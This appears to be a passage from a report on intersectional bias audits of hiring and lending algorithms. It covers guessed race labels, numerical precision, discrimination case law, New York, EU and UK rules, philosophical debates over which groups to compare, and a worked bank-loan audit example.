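Chance also affects comparisons between models. Each of Tomar's audits compared five ways of training or adjusting a model, including one with no fairness measure, and used a fixed rule to recommend one of the five. The audits grouped people by race, by sex and by both together.

Much of the apparent conflict between separate and joint audits in Tomar's results was ordinary variation between models rather than harm that fairness methods caused at the intersections. When a fairness method reduced the gap by race or by sex by at least 1 point, the joint results got worse in 69.9% of cases, meaning that either the gap across cells widened or accuracy fell in the worst cell. Tomar also compared pairs of ordinary models trained with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. When one model in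 a pair had a smaller gap by race or sex, its joint results were worse in 55.0% of cases, although neither model used a fairness method.

One method, which gives each group its own cut-off to equalise error rates, was far above this baseline at 94.2%. Nearly all of those cases involved models that lost too much accuracy to be acceptable under the audit's main rule. Among the acceptable models, the figure was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from 55.0%.

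In 58.4% of the pairs of ordinary models, the two models also differed in which combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy. An employer who used a single audit to decide which group to help might choose a different group after a rerun.

Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training and adjustment methods. This changed the recommended method in 37.3% of cases, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which changed it in 53.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the new seed also changed which records were sampled.

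Auditors still need to account for missing labels, because Tomar measured the gaps with complete labels, which auditors usually don't have. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 black applicants, and 40 of the 50 selected but only 20 of the 50 rejected report their race. The auditor would calculate a selection rate of 40 out of 60, or 67%. If all applicants of other races report their race and the model selects half of them, the audit would show an advantage for black applicants that doesn't exist.

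### Guessing people's race

When race labels are missing, auditors commonly estimate them by combining a person's first name, surname and area of residence with census data to calculate the probability of each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter to the most likely group, then compared average monthly car insurance premiums across these groups, using premiums for a standard driver with each voter's age, gender and ZIP code.

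These are the differences from white voters, in dollars a month:

| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing groups | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows what would happen if wrong guesses only mixed the groups together. Of the voters the method labelled black, 74% had reported being black and 22% white. If everyone paid the average premium for their reported race, the people labelled black would pay an average of $2.08 more than voters who reported being white. The people labelled white would pay $0.37 more than those same voters, because some people labelled white belong to other groups. The gap between the two labels would therefore be $1.71, well below the true $2.66.

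However, the actual gap with guessed race was $3.42, because the mistakes were not random. The method uses location, so it is more likely to label someone black in an area where many residents are black. Premiums also depend on location, so the gap with guessed race includes some of the difference between neighbourhoods as well as between racial groups.

Guessing race also changed which group appeared worst off, from Hispanic voters by reported race to black voters by guessed race, as measured by who faced the highest premiums. A larger sample would not fix this, because sampling error is already small with 1.85 million people. A confidence interval based on guessed labels could be very narrow around the wrong figure.

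### Verdicts near the threshold

If a result is close to an auditor's limit, even the way a computer rounds numbers can affect the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) ran the same trained models on the same records at different numerical precisions. It tested models for tabular data and two language models on tasks such as predicting income and hospital readmission.

Changing only the arithmetic altered some individual decisions but no verdict in the planned tests. The lower-precision settings that companies use to run models more cheaply can also round the model's stored weights or change the software, so their effects aren't due to arithmetic alone. In the tabular models and the smaller language model, these settings changed 6 of 60 verdicts on whether a gap exceeded 5 points. All six were among the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the 5-point limit.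 No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed.

The larger language model showed the same pattern, as 2 of its 5 uncertain verdicts changed and none of the other 15 did. In one case, a low-precision setting reduced the gap between men and women from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed. But it also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cut-off to select the original number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

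The pattern doesn't always hold. At another cut-off, which the researchers examined later, a low-precision setting reversed a verdict even though the interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points and excluded the limit. Small groups make such changes more likely because each decision has a larger effect on the selection rate. In a group of 20 people, changing one decision moves the rate by 5 points.

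## Which groups the law tells auditors to compare

In 1976, a federal judge in St. Louis ruled that black women could sue General Motors for sex discrimination or race discrimination, but not for discrimination against black women specifically. US courts faced the choice between separate and joint groups long before employers used software to screen applicants. Later courts accepted claims based on combinations of attributes, and New York City now requires audits of hiring tools to report figures for joint groups. But most laws still leave open some choices about what to compare, such as which attributes to combine or whether to pool data from different jobs.

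### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Five black women brought *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* after losing their jobs at GM's St. Louis plant. The company's agreement with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but before 1970 GM had employed only one black woman, a janitor, according to the appeals court's opinion. Black women hired later had little seniority to protect them. The plaintiffs argued that the layoff rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination.

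The trial judge considered sex and race in turn. GM had hired white women in years when it hired no black women. According to the legal article *Intersectionality*, the judge took this as evidence that the company had not discriminated by sex. The judge thought the race claim belonged in another suit, whose plaintiffs included black men. The Women's History Network quotes the judge's objection to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

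Hiring some women doesn't show that a company hires women at the same rate as men. Suppose a company hires 20% each of the white women, white men and black men who apply, but no black women. If black women make up 15% of female applicants, the company hires 17% of all women, an impact ratio of 0.85, and passes an audit by sex. If half of the black applicants are women, it hires 10% of black applicants and fails an audit by race with a ratio of 0.5. Auditing each attribute separately could have revealed a problem, but the result would have suggested that it affected black applicants in general, even though the company hired black men at the same rate as white applicants.

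In 1977, the appeals court upheld part of the ruling for different reasons and sent part of it back. The Supreme Court had just held that federal law protects genuine seniority systems, even if they prolong the effects of discrimination from before the law took effect. The trial judge's refusal to combine race and sex therefore didn't decide the appeal.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used the case to criticise what she called the "single-axis framework" of discrimination law. Courts took white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and black men's as the model of race discrimination. The law protected black women only where their treatment resembled that of one of these groups.

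Crenshaw also discussed *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which the courts would not let a black woman represent all of the company's female employees because she had complained of discrimination against her as a black woman. She then had to make her case with figures for black women alone, and few black women held the relevant jobs. A court that recognises a joint group can still leave the plaintiff with too little data to prove discrimination.

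### Courts that accepted combined claims

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a black woman sued a Texas agency that had passed her over for promotion. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against black women even if it treats black men and white women fairly, so fair treatment of those two groups is not a defence.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994). Maivan Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, had applied to direct a law school's programme in Pacific and Asian legal studies. The hiring committee had seriously considered an Asian man and a white woman, which the trial court counted in the university's favour. The appeals court held that this didn't answer Lam's claim, since people may hold stereotypes about Asian women that they don't apply to Asian men or white women.

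These decisions don't bind courts nationwide, and a trial court in Washington, D.C., narrowed the approach taken in *Jefferies*. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), it allowed plaintiffs to combine only two characteristics because it feared that employers would otherwise face claims from an endless number of subgroups. That limit would rule out a claim combining race, sex and age against a model that rejects black women only if they are over 50.

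*Jefferies* and *Lam* concerned *disparate treatment*, meaning that an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A bias audit usually provides evidence of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. The Tenth Circuit extended combined claims to disparate impact in *Frappied v. Affinity Blackhawk Gaming* (2020), which concerned layoffs of women over 40 at a Colorado casino. The court allowed their claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, even though that law covers sex but not age.

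### New York City's required ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. A 2023 rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make nine separate groups and 14 combined groups.

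The rule takes these categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large US employers reported their workers' race and sex to the federal government. The categories don't include age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without changing any required ratio, as long as the age mix was similar in every group.

DCWP's rule includes two worked examples, a tool that screens résumés and a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the scoring example, the rate for each group is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. These are the lowest ratios in each comparison:

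| Comparison | Résumé screening | Culture fit |
|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women, 0.979 | Women, 0.82 |
| By race or ethnicity | Black applicants, 0.84 | White applicants, 0.58 |
| Combined | Native American women, 0.789 | Asian women, 0.33 |

The résumé tool passes the four-fifths rule in both separate comparisons but fails the joint one. The culture-fit tool fails by race alone, but the worst-off group changes from white applicants to Asian women in the joint comparison. DCWP's examples contain two kinds of reversal, although DCWP doesn't comment on either in the rule.

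The résumé tool's failure is based on very little evidence. It selected 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41%, compared with 52% of white men. If it had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The table by race also contains an error. It lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, while the combined table has 172 of 395. Correcting this lowers the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84, but the tool still passes by race.

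An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants in the combined table. Without the categories below 2%, the lowest combined ratio is 0.806, for black men, and the tool passes. The tool can therefore pass or fail on the same data, depending on whether the auditor uses the exclusion. The auditor must still publish the number of people in each excluded category, their selection rate and the reason for leaving them out, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

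A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to measure. In the culture-fit example, two cells have only four of the 168 applicants each. That is 2.4%, so the auditor must include both cells, even though one person's score can change a cell's ratio by a third. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999, which is large enough to measure precisely.

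Auditors must leave people of unknown sex or race out of the ratios but report how many there are. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out guessing the missing data. This avoids the errors that guessed race introduced into the North Carolina insurance comparison, but it means the ratios cover only people who disclosed their sex and race.

A low ratio has no automatic consequence under Local Law 144. Employers must publish the results, and DCWP refers them to other anti-discrimination laws on whether they have to act. Employers' discretion over whether their tools fall under the law weakens it further, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

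### One job or all jobs

Local Law 144 doesn't settle whether an auditor should pool jobs. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. According to DCWP, the companies need not have used the tool for the same type of position. The résumé example puts applicants to several employers into a single set of tables. Bommasani and colleagues read this as an indication that auditors should merge all the data, and note that the guidance never addresses the difference between pooled and per-position ratios. The requirements are a minimum, so an auditor can add figures for each job, but a vendor like pymetrics could publish only its pooled ratios.

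Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 source of the four-fifths rule, employers should keep information on adverse impact separately for each job. An employer may rely on another organisation's study of whether a test is valid only if workers in both jobs perform substantially the same major tasks, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*.

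But for these records, the Guidelines list only the sexes and individual racial and ethnic groups, not combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. An employer could therefore follow both sets of rules and still miss a disparity. Suppose a tool screens applicants for ten jobs, each with 100 black women, 100 black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. In nine jobs, it selects 50% of each group. In the tenth, it selects 60% of black men and white women but 40% of black women and white men.

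| Audit of the same decisions | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Each job, by sex and by race | 1.00 |
| All jobs pooled, by sex and race combined | 0.96 |
| Each job, by sex and race combined | 0.67 |

The Guidelines call for the comparison in the top row and Local Law 144 permits the pooled one, but neither requires the comparison in which the tool fails.

An employer can also pool the stages of a hiring process. Under the Guidelines, agencies normally look first at the whole process for a job, and examine its parts if it has an adverse impact. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state gave a written test to 48 black and 259 white candidates for promotion. The pass rate was 54% for black candidates and 80% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white candidates, so black candidates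 did worse on the test but better overall.

The court held that the employer couldn't use the final figures to defend the test, because Title VII protects individuals, including the black candidates who failed at the first stage. Similarly, if a company uses software for a first screening and it puts a group at a disadvantage, favourable decisions later in the process don't prevent a claim about the screening.

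### Federal enforcement since 2025

Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims. Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps for deciding them. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

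The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

The June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, goes further. It concludes that disparities should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and that courts should presume hiring requirements to be job-related. On this reading, a low impact ratio would rarely be enough to win a case, however the auditor formed the groups.

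The opinion also requires plaintiffs to trace a disparity to a specific practice. It cites *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most workers in other jobs there were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison alone couldn't support a claim. An audit of one tool's decisions on applicants for one job fits this requirement much better than figures for a whole workforce or a vendor's entire client list.

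One of the opinion's arguments is that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. Joint audits make a finding of disparate impact more likely, because even a fair model will almost always fail the four-fifths rule when an auditor divides 1,000 applicants into twenty groups. This is a reason to require statistical evidence, but it doesn't show that disparities that remain after proper testing are harmless.

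The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Workers can bring their own lawsuits, and courts will decide whether to accept the department's reading. The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. If the EEOC's proposal to rescind its guidance becomes final, it would remove the federal per-job instructions but wouldn't change Title VII.

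Employers also face a legal risk if they respond to an audit by changing results according to race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A low ratio in a cell of 17 people would be a weak reason to discard results.

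New York's rule contains its own definition of the impact ratio, so that definition would still apply without the federal Guidelines. But the rule defines its categories as those employers must report on the federal EEO-1 form. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1 reporting requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), so the city may need to write its own list of categories.

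### California and the United Kingdom

California's Senate Bill 1137, in force since January 1, 2025, provides that the characteristics protected by the state's civil rights laws include any combination of them. Unlike the court in *Judge v. Marsh*, which set a limit of two, the legislature did not limit how many characteristics can be combined, so a claim about black women over 50 is possible.

The bill doesn't tell auditors which combinations to test, and neither do California's regulations on automated employment decisions, which took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations don't require a bias audit, but they make the quality and scope of an employer's testing relevant when someone brings a discrimination claim. An employer that tested sex and race only separately would probably have weaker evidence against a claim of discrimination against black women than one that had also tested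 the combination.

The UK Parliament passed a narrower provision in 2010 that has never taken effect. Section 14 of the Equality Act, *Combined discrimination* (2024) in the official online text, covers less favourable treatment because of a combination of two of these characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The claimant wouldn't have to prove discrimination on either characteristic separately. But the section covers only direct discrimination, roughly equivalent to disparate treatment, so it wouldn't support a claim based only on unequal selection rates.

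Section 14 compares the claimant with someone who shares neither characteristic, so it would compare a black woman with a white man. An auditor who applied this to selection rates would detect compounding, as in the earlier table, where the model selected 43% of black women and 60% of white men. The auditor would miss the cancellation example, where the model selected 40% of both groups but selected black men and white women at higher rates.

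Without section 14, claimants have to rely on each ground separately. In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), an Asian woman alleged both race and sex discrimination, and the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal should have considered the evidence for each separately.

The Labour government has promised to strengthen protection against dual discrimination. It announced a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill in July 2024 but had not introduced legislation by May 12, 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026). Work is further along on another part of the bill, which would require employers with at least 250 workers to report pay gaps by ethnicity and disability. The government published its plans for this requirement in March 2026 but gave no start date, according to Brightmine's *Ethnicity and disability pay gap reporting*.

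### The European Union

The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with one or more other protected grounds, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Courts and authorities can take such combinations into account when they set compensation or penalties. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

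However, the directive explicitly doesn't require employers to collect data on any protected ground other than sex. An employer's pay report can therefore show a gap between women and men but not between, for example, disabled women and other workers. Someone who suspects a combined disadvantage would need other evidence.

The directive is more demanding about jobs. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the pay gap for the whole organisation and for each category of workers doing the same work or work of equal value. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if average pay for women and men in any category differs by at least 5% and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months. A company therefore can't satisfy the directive with a small overall gap if large gaps within individual categories cancel out. The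 first reports, from employers with at least 150 workers, are due by June 7, 2027.

The EU's AI Act covers more characteristics but is much less specific about how to compare groups. It classifies software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the system will be used on, and the documentation must report accuracy for specific groups.

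But the act doesn't list those groups or require audits of their combinations. It also doesn't specify a fairness metric, a threshold or whether to report results for each job. It does allow developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which makes joint audits possible where the data exist.

The EU has postponed these duties since Bommasani and colleagues gave their start date as August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are December 2, 2027, which applies to hiring software, and August 2, 2028, which applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

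## How to choose and justify the groups in an audit

Most laws leave auditors to choose and defend their own groups. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an audit should focus on broad groups or on combinations, and about where to stop dividing people. Some deny that dividing people into subgroups captures intersectionality at all.

### Broad groups or combinations

The main argument for auditing combinations is that a model can harm one combination alone, for example by rejecting only older black women. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, start from the view that systems of power based on gender, race, class and disability interlock, so people disadvantaged in several ways can face distinct problems. They therefore proposed differential fairness, the measure that does not weight groups by size. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky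 (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, object to size-weighted measures because these give the least weight to underrepresented groups, which arguably should be the focus.

The practical argument for broad groups is that auditors can measure them. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that a conclusive test needs enough data on every group and must account for anything else that affects the results. This is most feasible with a few prominent groups. They also note that many evaluations focus on groups that are already disadvantaged because a new disparity may compound existing injustice.

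Many philosophers add that discrimination concerns *socially salient* groups. As *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) explains, a group is salient if who people think belongs to it shapes how they interact in many areas of life. Race and sex define such groups, but bushy eyebrows don't. On this view, a model that badly treats people whom an algorithm has grouped together may be unfair to them without discriminating against them.

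The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson disagrees, arguing that hiring by eye colour should count as discrimination even if eye colour has no wider social importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a view on which any trait can be a basis for discrimination, so a restaurant that turns away Scorpios discriminates against them. Nepotism is a difficulty for a version of this view, because an employer who hires only relatives rejects everyone else for an irrelevant trait, but that seems to be a different wrong from discrimination.

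Salience can help an auditor choose attributes, but it is not a reason to keep them separate. Black women are a salient group too, and the court in *Jefferies* accepted that an employer can discriminate against them alone. A better objection to combining attributes is that some of the resulting groups have little data. This limits what an auditor can conclude about those groups, but it is not a reason to leave them out of the report. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single attributes and combinations, and Wang and colleagues suggest showing error bars for small groups alongside results for the larger groups that contain them.

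### Where to stop dividing

An auditor who combines race and sex has to decide whether to add age, disability, first language and visa status too. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that defining intersectional fairness as equal rates across cells leaves no good way to decide which attributes to include. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion cells, most of them empty. If the auditor keeps dividing, the groups eventually shrink to individuals, and requiring equal treatment of individuals no longer addresses racism or sexism in particular. But stopping earlier means choosing some groups over others, which is the problem joint audits were supposed to solve.

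Kong illustrates this with a company whose past records favour Asian men with work visas and degrees from the US East Coast over Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast. A hiring model trained on those records would learn the same preference. The auditor must decide whether the second group needs protection or its poorer record is a coincidence.

One common approach is to include only legally protected attributes. Kong objects that this leaves out people the law has not yet recognised, as it once left out gay people. Another approach is to include only groups with enough data, but some groups are rare in the data because of the disadvantages they face.

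The philosopher Lily Hu reaches a similar problem through *calibration*, which requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. Suppose a lender gives 200 borrowers a 60% chance of repaying, and 60 of the 100 black borrowers and 60 of the 100 white borrowers repay. The score is calibrated by race. But if 45 of the 100 self-employed borrowers and 75 of the 100 employees repay, the score is too high for the self-employed and too low for employees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for every possible group. Anyone who accepts a less accurate score therefore has to say which groups it should be calibrated for.

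*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats the small size of intersectional groups as both a statistical and a moral problem. It sets out what a solution should achieve and sketches one that uses hypothesis tests. These tests can show which disparities the data support, but an auditor must first decide which groups to test.

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes comparing only groups with some causal link to inequality. In a sexist society, for example, gender may define such a group. The paper conjectures that this requirement would make it harder to draw groups arbitrarily just to equalise their rates. The requirement doesn't set an exact stopping point, but critics can dispute the evidence for the causal link. Wang and colleagues similarly note that Crenshaw chose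 race and sex because of a specific failure in the law.

Kong is right that there is no general rule for when to stop subdividing groups. But an auditor can justify a stopping point for a particular decision with evidence about whom it is likely to harm. It is much harder to show that the choice of groups wasn't arbitrary if the auditor made it after seeing the results.

### Attributes and oppression

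Kong's more fundamental objection is that intersectionality concerns systems of oppression, while joint audits divide people by attributes. When face-analysis software fails on black women, the immediate cause may be that the training data contain few photographs of them. The deeper causes are the assumptions of the people who collected the photographs, the lack of diversity at technology companies and the poor working conditions of those who label data. Equalising the error rates would leave these deeper causes in place. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of fairness research, takes up Kong's observation that the field often reduces intersectionality to fairness between subgroups.

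Some people don't fit any of the groups in an audit. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary person who described going through an airport body scanner. The operator had to press a button for "male" or "female", and the scanner would flag Costanza-Chock's body as unusual either way. An auditor with the scanner's records could compare false alarms for men and women but not for nonbinary people, because the system had no category for them.

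Kong also denies that equal acceptance rates are enough for fairness. If 30 white men and 3 black women apply to a philosophy programme that accepts a third of each group, it admits 10 white men and 1 black woman, which preserves the severe underrepresentation of black women in philosophy. Kong thinks fairness may require a higher acceptance rate for black women. Others would reject that as unequal treatment of individual applicants, but the example shows a limit of the impact ratio, which compares acceptance rates among those who applied and doesn't measure underrepresentation in the applicant pool.

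Comparing cells can reveal that a system fails a group, though not why, and Kong accepts that equal treatment of subgroups is a step forward. The criticism is most useful when an auditor is planning the comparison. It is a reason to ask affected people what harms they face, to check whom the recorded categories leave out, and to avoid treating a ratio of 1 as proof of fairness.

### Planning a lending audit

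Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans, and an auditor will examine the 4,000 applications from one quarter. The auditor writes the audit plan before seeing any approval rates.

The plan begins with the decision and the possible harm. An applicant the bank wrongly refuses may have to pay more to borrow elsewhere. The bank can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so the auditor compares approval rates.

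The auditor then chooses the attributes. Debt advisers report that older women from racial minorities often come to them after a refusal, which is a reason to examine sex, race and age together. Two sexes, three racial groups and two age bands make 12 cells. Every applicant in this example chose one of the listed categories, but in a real audit a category such as "other" needs attention because it may contain a distinct group. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic.

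The plan also specifies which decisions to pool. The auditor pools decisions from all branches because they use the same model and cut-off, but leaves out mortgage decisions, which use a different model and involve different applicants.

Finally, the plan defines failure. The bank fails if any group has both an impact ratio below 0.8, a threshold borrowed from hiring, and an approval rate significantly below that of all other applicants. The same rule applies to broad groups and cells because a refusal does the same harm whether the bank disfavours all women or only older black women. Testing broad groups can also reveal a disparity spread over cells that are too small to test individually.

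The auditor will run 17 tests: one for sex, one for age, three for race and 12 for the cells. With a Bonferroni correction, z must reach 2.97 instead of 1.96.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish *confirmatory* evaluations, which can provide conclusive evidence, from *exploratory* ones, which can only suggest what to test next. A confirmatory evaluation needs hypotheses stated in advance and must account for other possible explanations of the results. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. The bank's auditor has stated the hypotheses but has not accounted for income or debt, so the audit can confirm a disparity but not its cause.

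### When the groupings disagree

The bank passes all three separate audits, which show little difference between groups. It approved 59% of women and 61% of men, a ratio of 0.97. It approved 59% of applicants aged 50 or over and 61% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.96. It approved 55% of black, 61% of Asian and 62% of white applicants, and the lowest ratio is 0.90.

These are the results for the cells, with intervals corrected for the 17 tests:

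| Cell | Applicants | Approved | Interval | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men under 50 | 700 | 62% | 57–67% | 0.98 |
| White men 50 or over | 600 | 61% | 55–67% | 0.97 |
| White women under 50 | 700 | 61% | 56–66% | 0.97 |
| White women 50 or over | 600 | 62% | 56–68% | 0.98 |
| Black men under 50 | 250 | 58% | 49–67% | 0.92 |
| Black men 50 or over | 200 | 59% | 49–69% | 0.94 |
| Black women under 50 | 250 | 60% | 51–69% | 0.95 |
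| Black women 50 or over | 200 | 42% | 32–52% | 0.67 |
| Asian men under 50 | 200 | 63% | 53–73% | 1.00 |
| Asian men 50 or over | 75 | 60% | 43–77% | 0.95 |
| Asian women under 50 | 200 | 61% | 51–71% | 0.97 |
| Asian women 50 or over | 25 | 44% | 14–74% | 0.70 |

Two cells have ratios below 0.8. For older black women, the difference from all other applicants gives a z of 5.3, far above the required 2.97, so the bank fails. If it had approved these women at the same rate as everyone else, about 38 more would have received loans. The result doesn't depend on which cell has the highest rate, since the ratio is still 0.69 when the auditor compares these women with all other applicants.

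For older Asian women, z is only 1.6. The bank approved 11 of the 25 applicants, and the test could have confirmed a disparity only if the bank had approved 7 or fewer. The auditor should add later applications until there are enough to test this group properly.

The difference between black applicants and everyone else is also statistically significant (z = 3.3), but the ratio of 0.90 is above the threshold. Most of this difference comes from older black women. Without them, the approval rate for black applicants would be 59%.

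The auditor's summary could read:

> The bank fails this audit. It approved 84 of 200 black women aged 50 or over (42%), compared with 61% of all other applicants. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The bank did not fail when we compared applicants by sex, age or race alone. Under our plan, a failure for any one combination of sex, age and race was enough to fail the bank, because a refusal does the same harm whether it affects a broad group or a narrow one. We had too few applications from Asian women aged 50 or over to reach a conclusion about them. We have not established why the bank refused older black women more often.

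The full table should accompany this summary, so that a reader who prefers broad groups can see what the verdict would have been.

To investigate the cause, the auditor could compare older black women with other applicants who have similar incomes and debts. The comparison should cover the full range of incomes because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, holding another factor at one value can hide a disparity. For example, an evaluator who tests face detection only in good light can miss that poor light affects people with darker skin more.

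The auditor can also search the data for groups not in the plan. Suppose the auditor finds that the bank approved only 18 of 40 self-employed Asian applicants, or 45%. The auditor should report this as a suspicion and test it on the next quarter's applications. If the bank then approves 25 of 42, or 60%, the new data don't support the suspicion. Neither figure should affect the original verdict.

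### Choosing groups for a repair

If the bank had seen only the results by race, it might have tried to close the 6-point gap between black and white applicants. Raising the approval rate by 6 points in every cell of black applicants would close it. But that would still leave older black women at only 48%, while younger black women would reach 66%, the highest rate of any cell. The bank would do better to find out which part of the model or its data disadvantages older black women.

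In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of groups affects debiasing. Their models predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, so that staff can arrange one early. The data cover 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital that treats adults and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

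The researchers trained models without any fairness correction, with corrections for race, ethnicity and gender separately, and for combinations of these attributes. One type of correction adjusts predictions to reduce *calibration error*, the difference between predicted and actual admission rates. The other trains a model to reduce *false negatives* in the group where they are most common. A false negative here is an admitted patient whom the model expected to go home.

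These are the average errors across the combined groups:

| Measure | No correction | Separate attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adult hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, adult hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Correcting for combinations of attributes improved calibration the most. Correcting for each attribute separately achieved half of that improvement at the adult hospital and about four-fifths at the children's hospital. Some groups gained more than average from the combined corrections. For Asian men at the adult hospital, calibration error was 0.091 with separate corrections and 0.062 with combined ones.

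The corrections hardly affected the models' overall ability to rank patients by risk. But at the children's hospital, reducing false negatives for combined groups lowered a measure of precision from 0.67 to 0.64. Precision fell mainly at cut-offs so strict that the model would miss most admissions.

The comparison favours the combined corrections somewhat, because the researchers measured success on the same groups that those corrections target. They also left out groups that made up less than 0.1% of patients. The results were statistically significant over 100 random divisions of the records, so the improvement didn't depend on one lucky division, but other hospitals may not see the same benefit.

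The most detailed groups aren't always best for training a model, even if they are best for auditing it. Wang and colleagues trained models on US census data with Asian people and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten, and measured every model's fairness across the most detailed groups. When the models predicted long journeys to work, a model trained with two groups had the smallest gap, 3 percentage points. A model can learn accidental patterns from very small groups, and similar groups may benefit from sharing data.

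Whether sharing data across groups helps depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues predicted the incomes of black women, models trained only on white men did about as well as models trained only on black women, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. For journeys to work, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.67. A developer therefore needs to try several groupings and check each result on the detailed groups.

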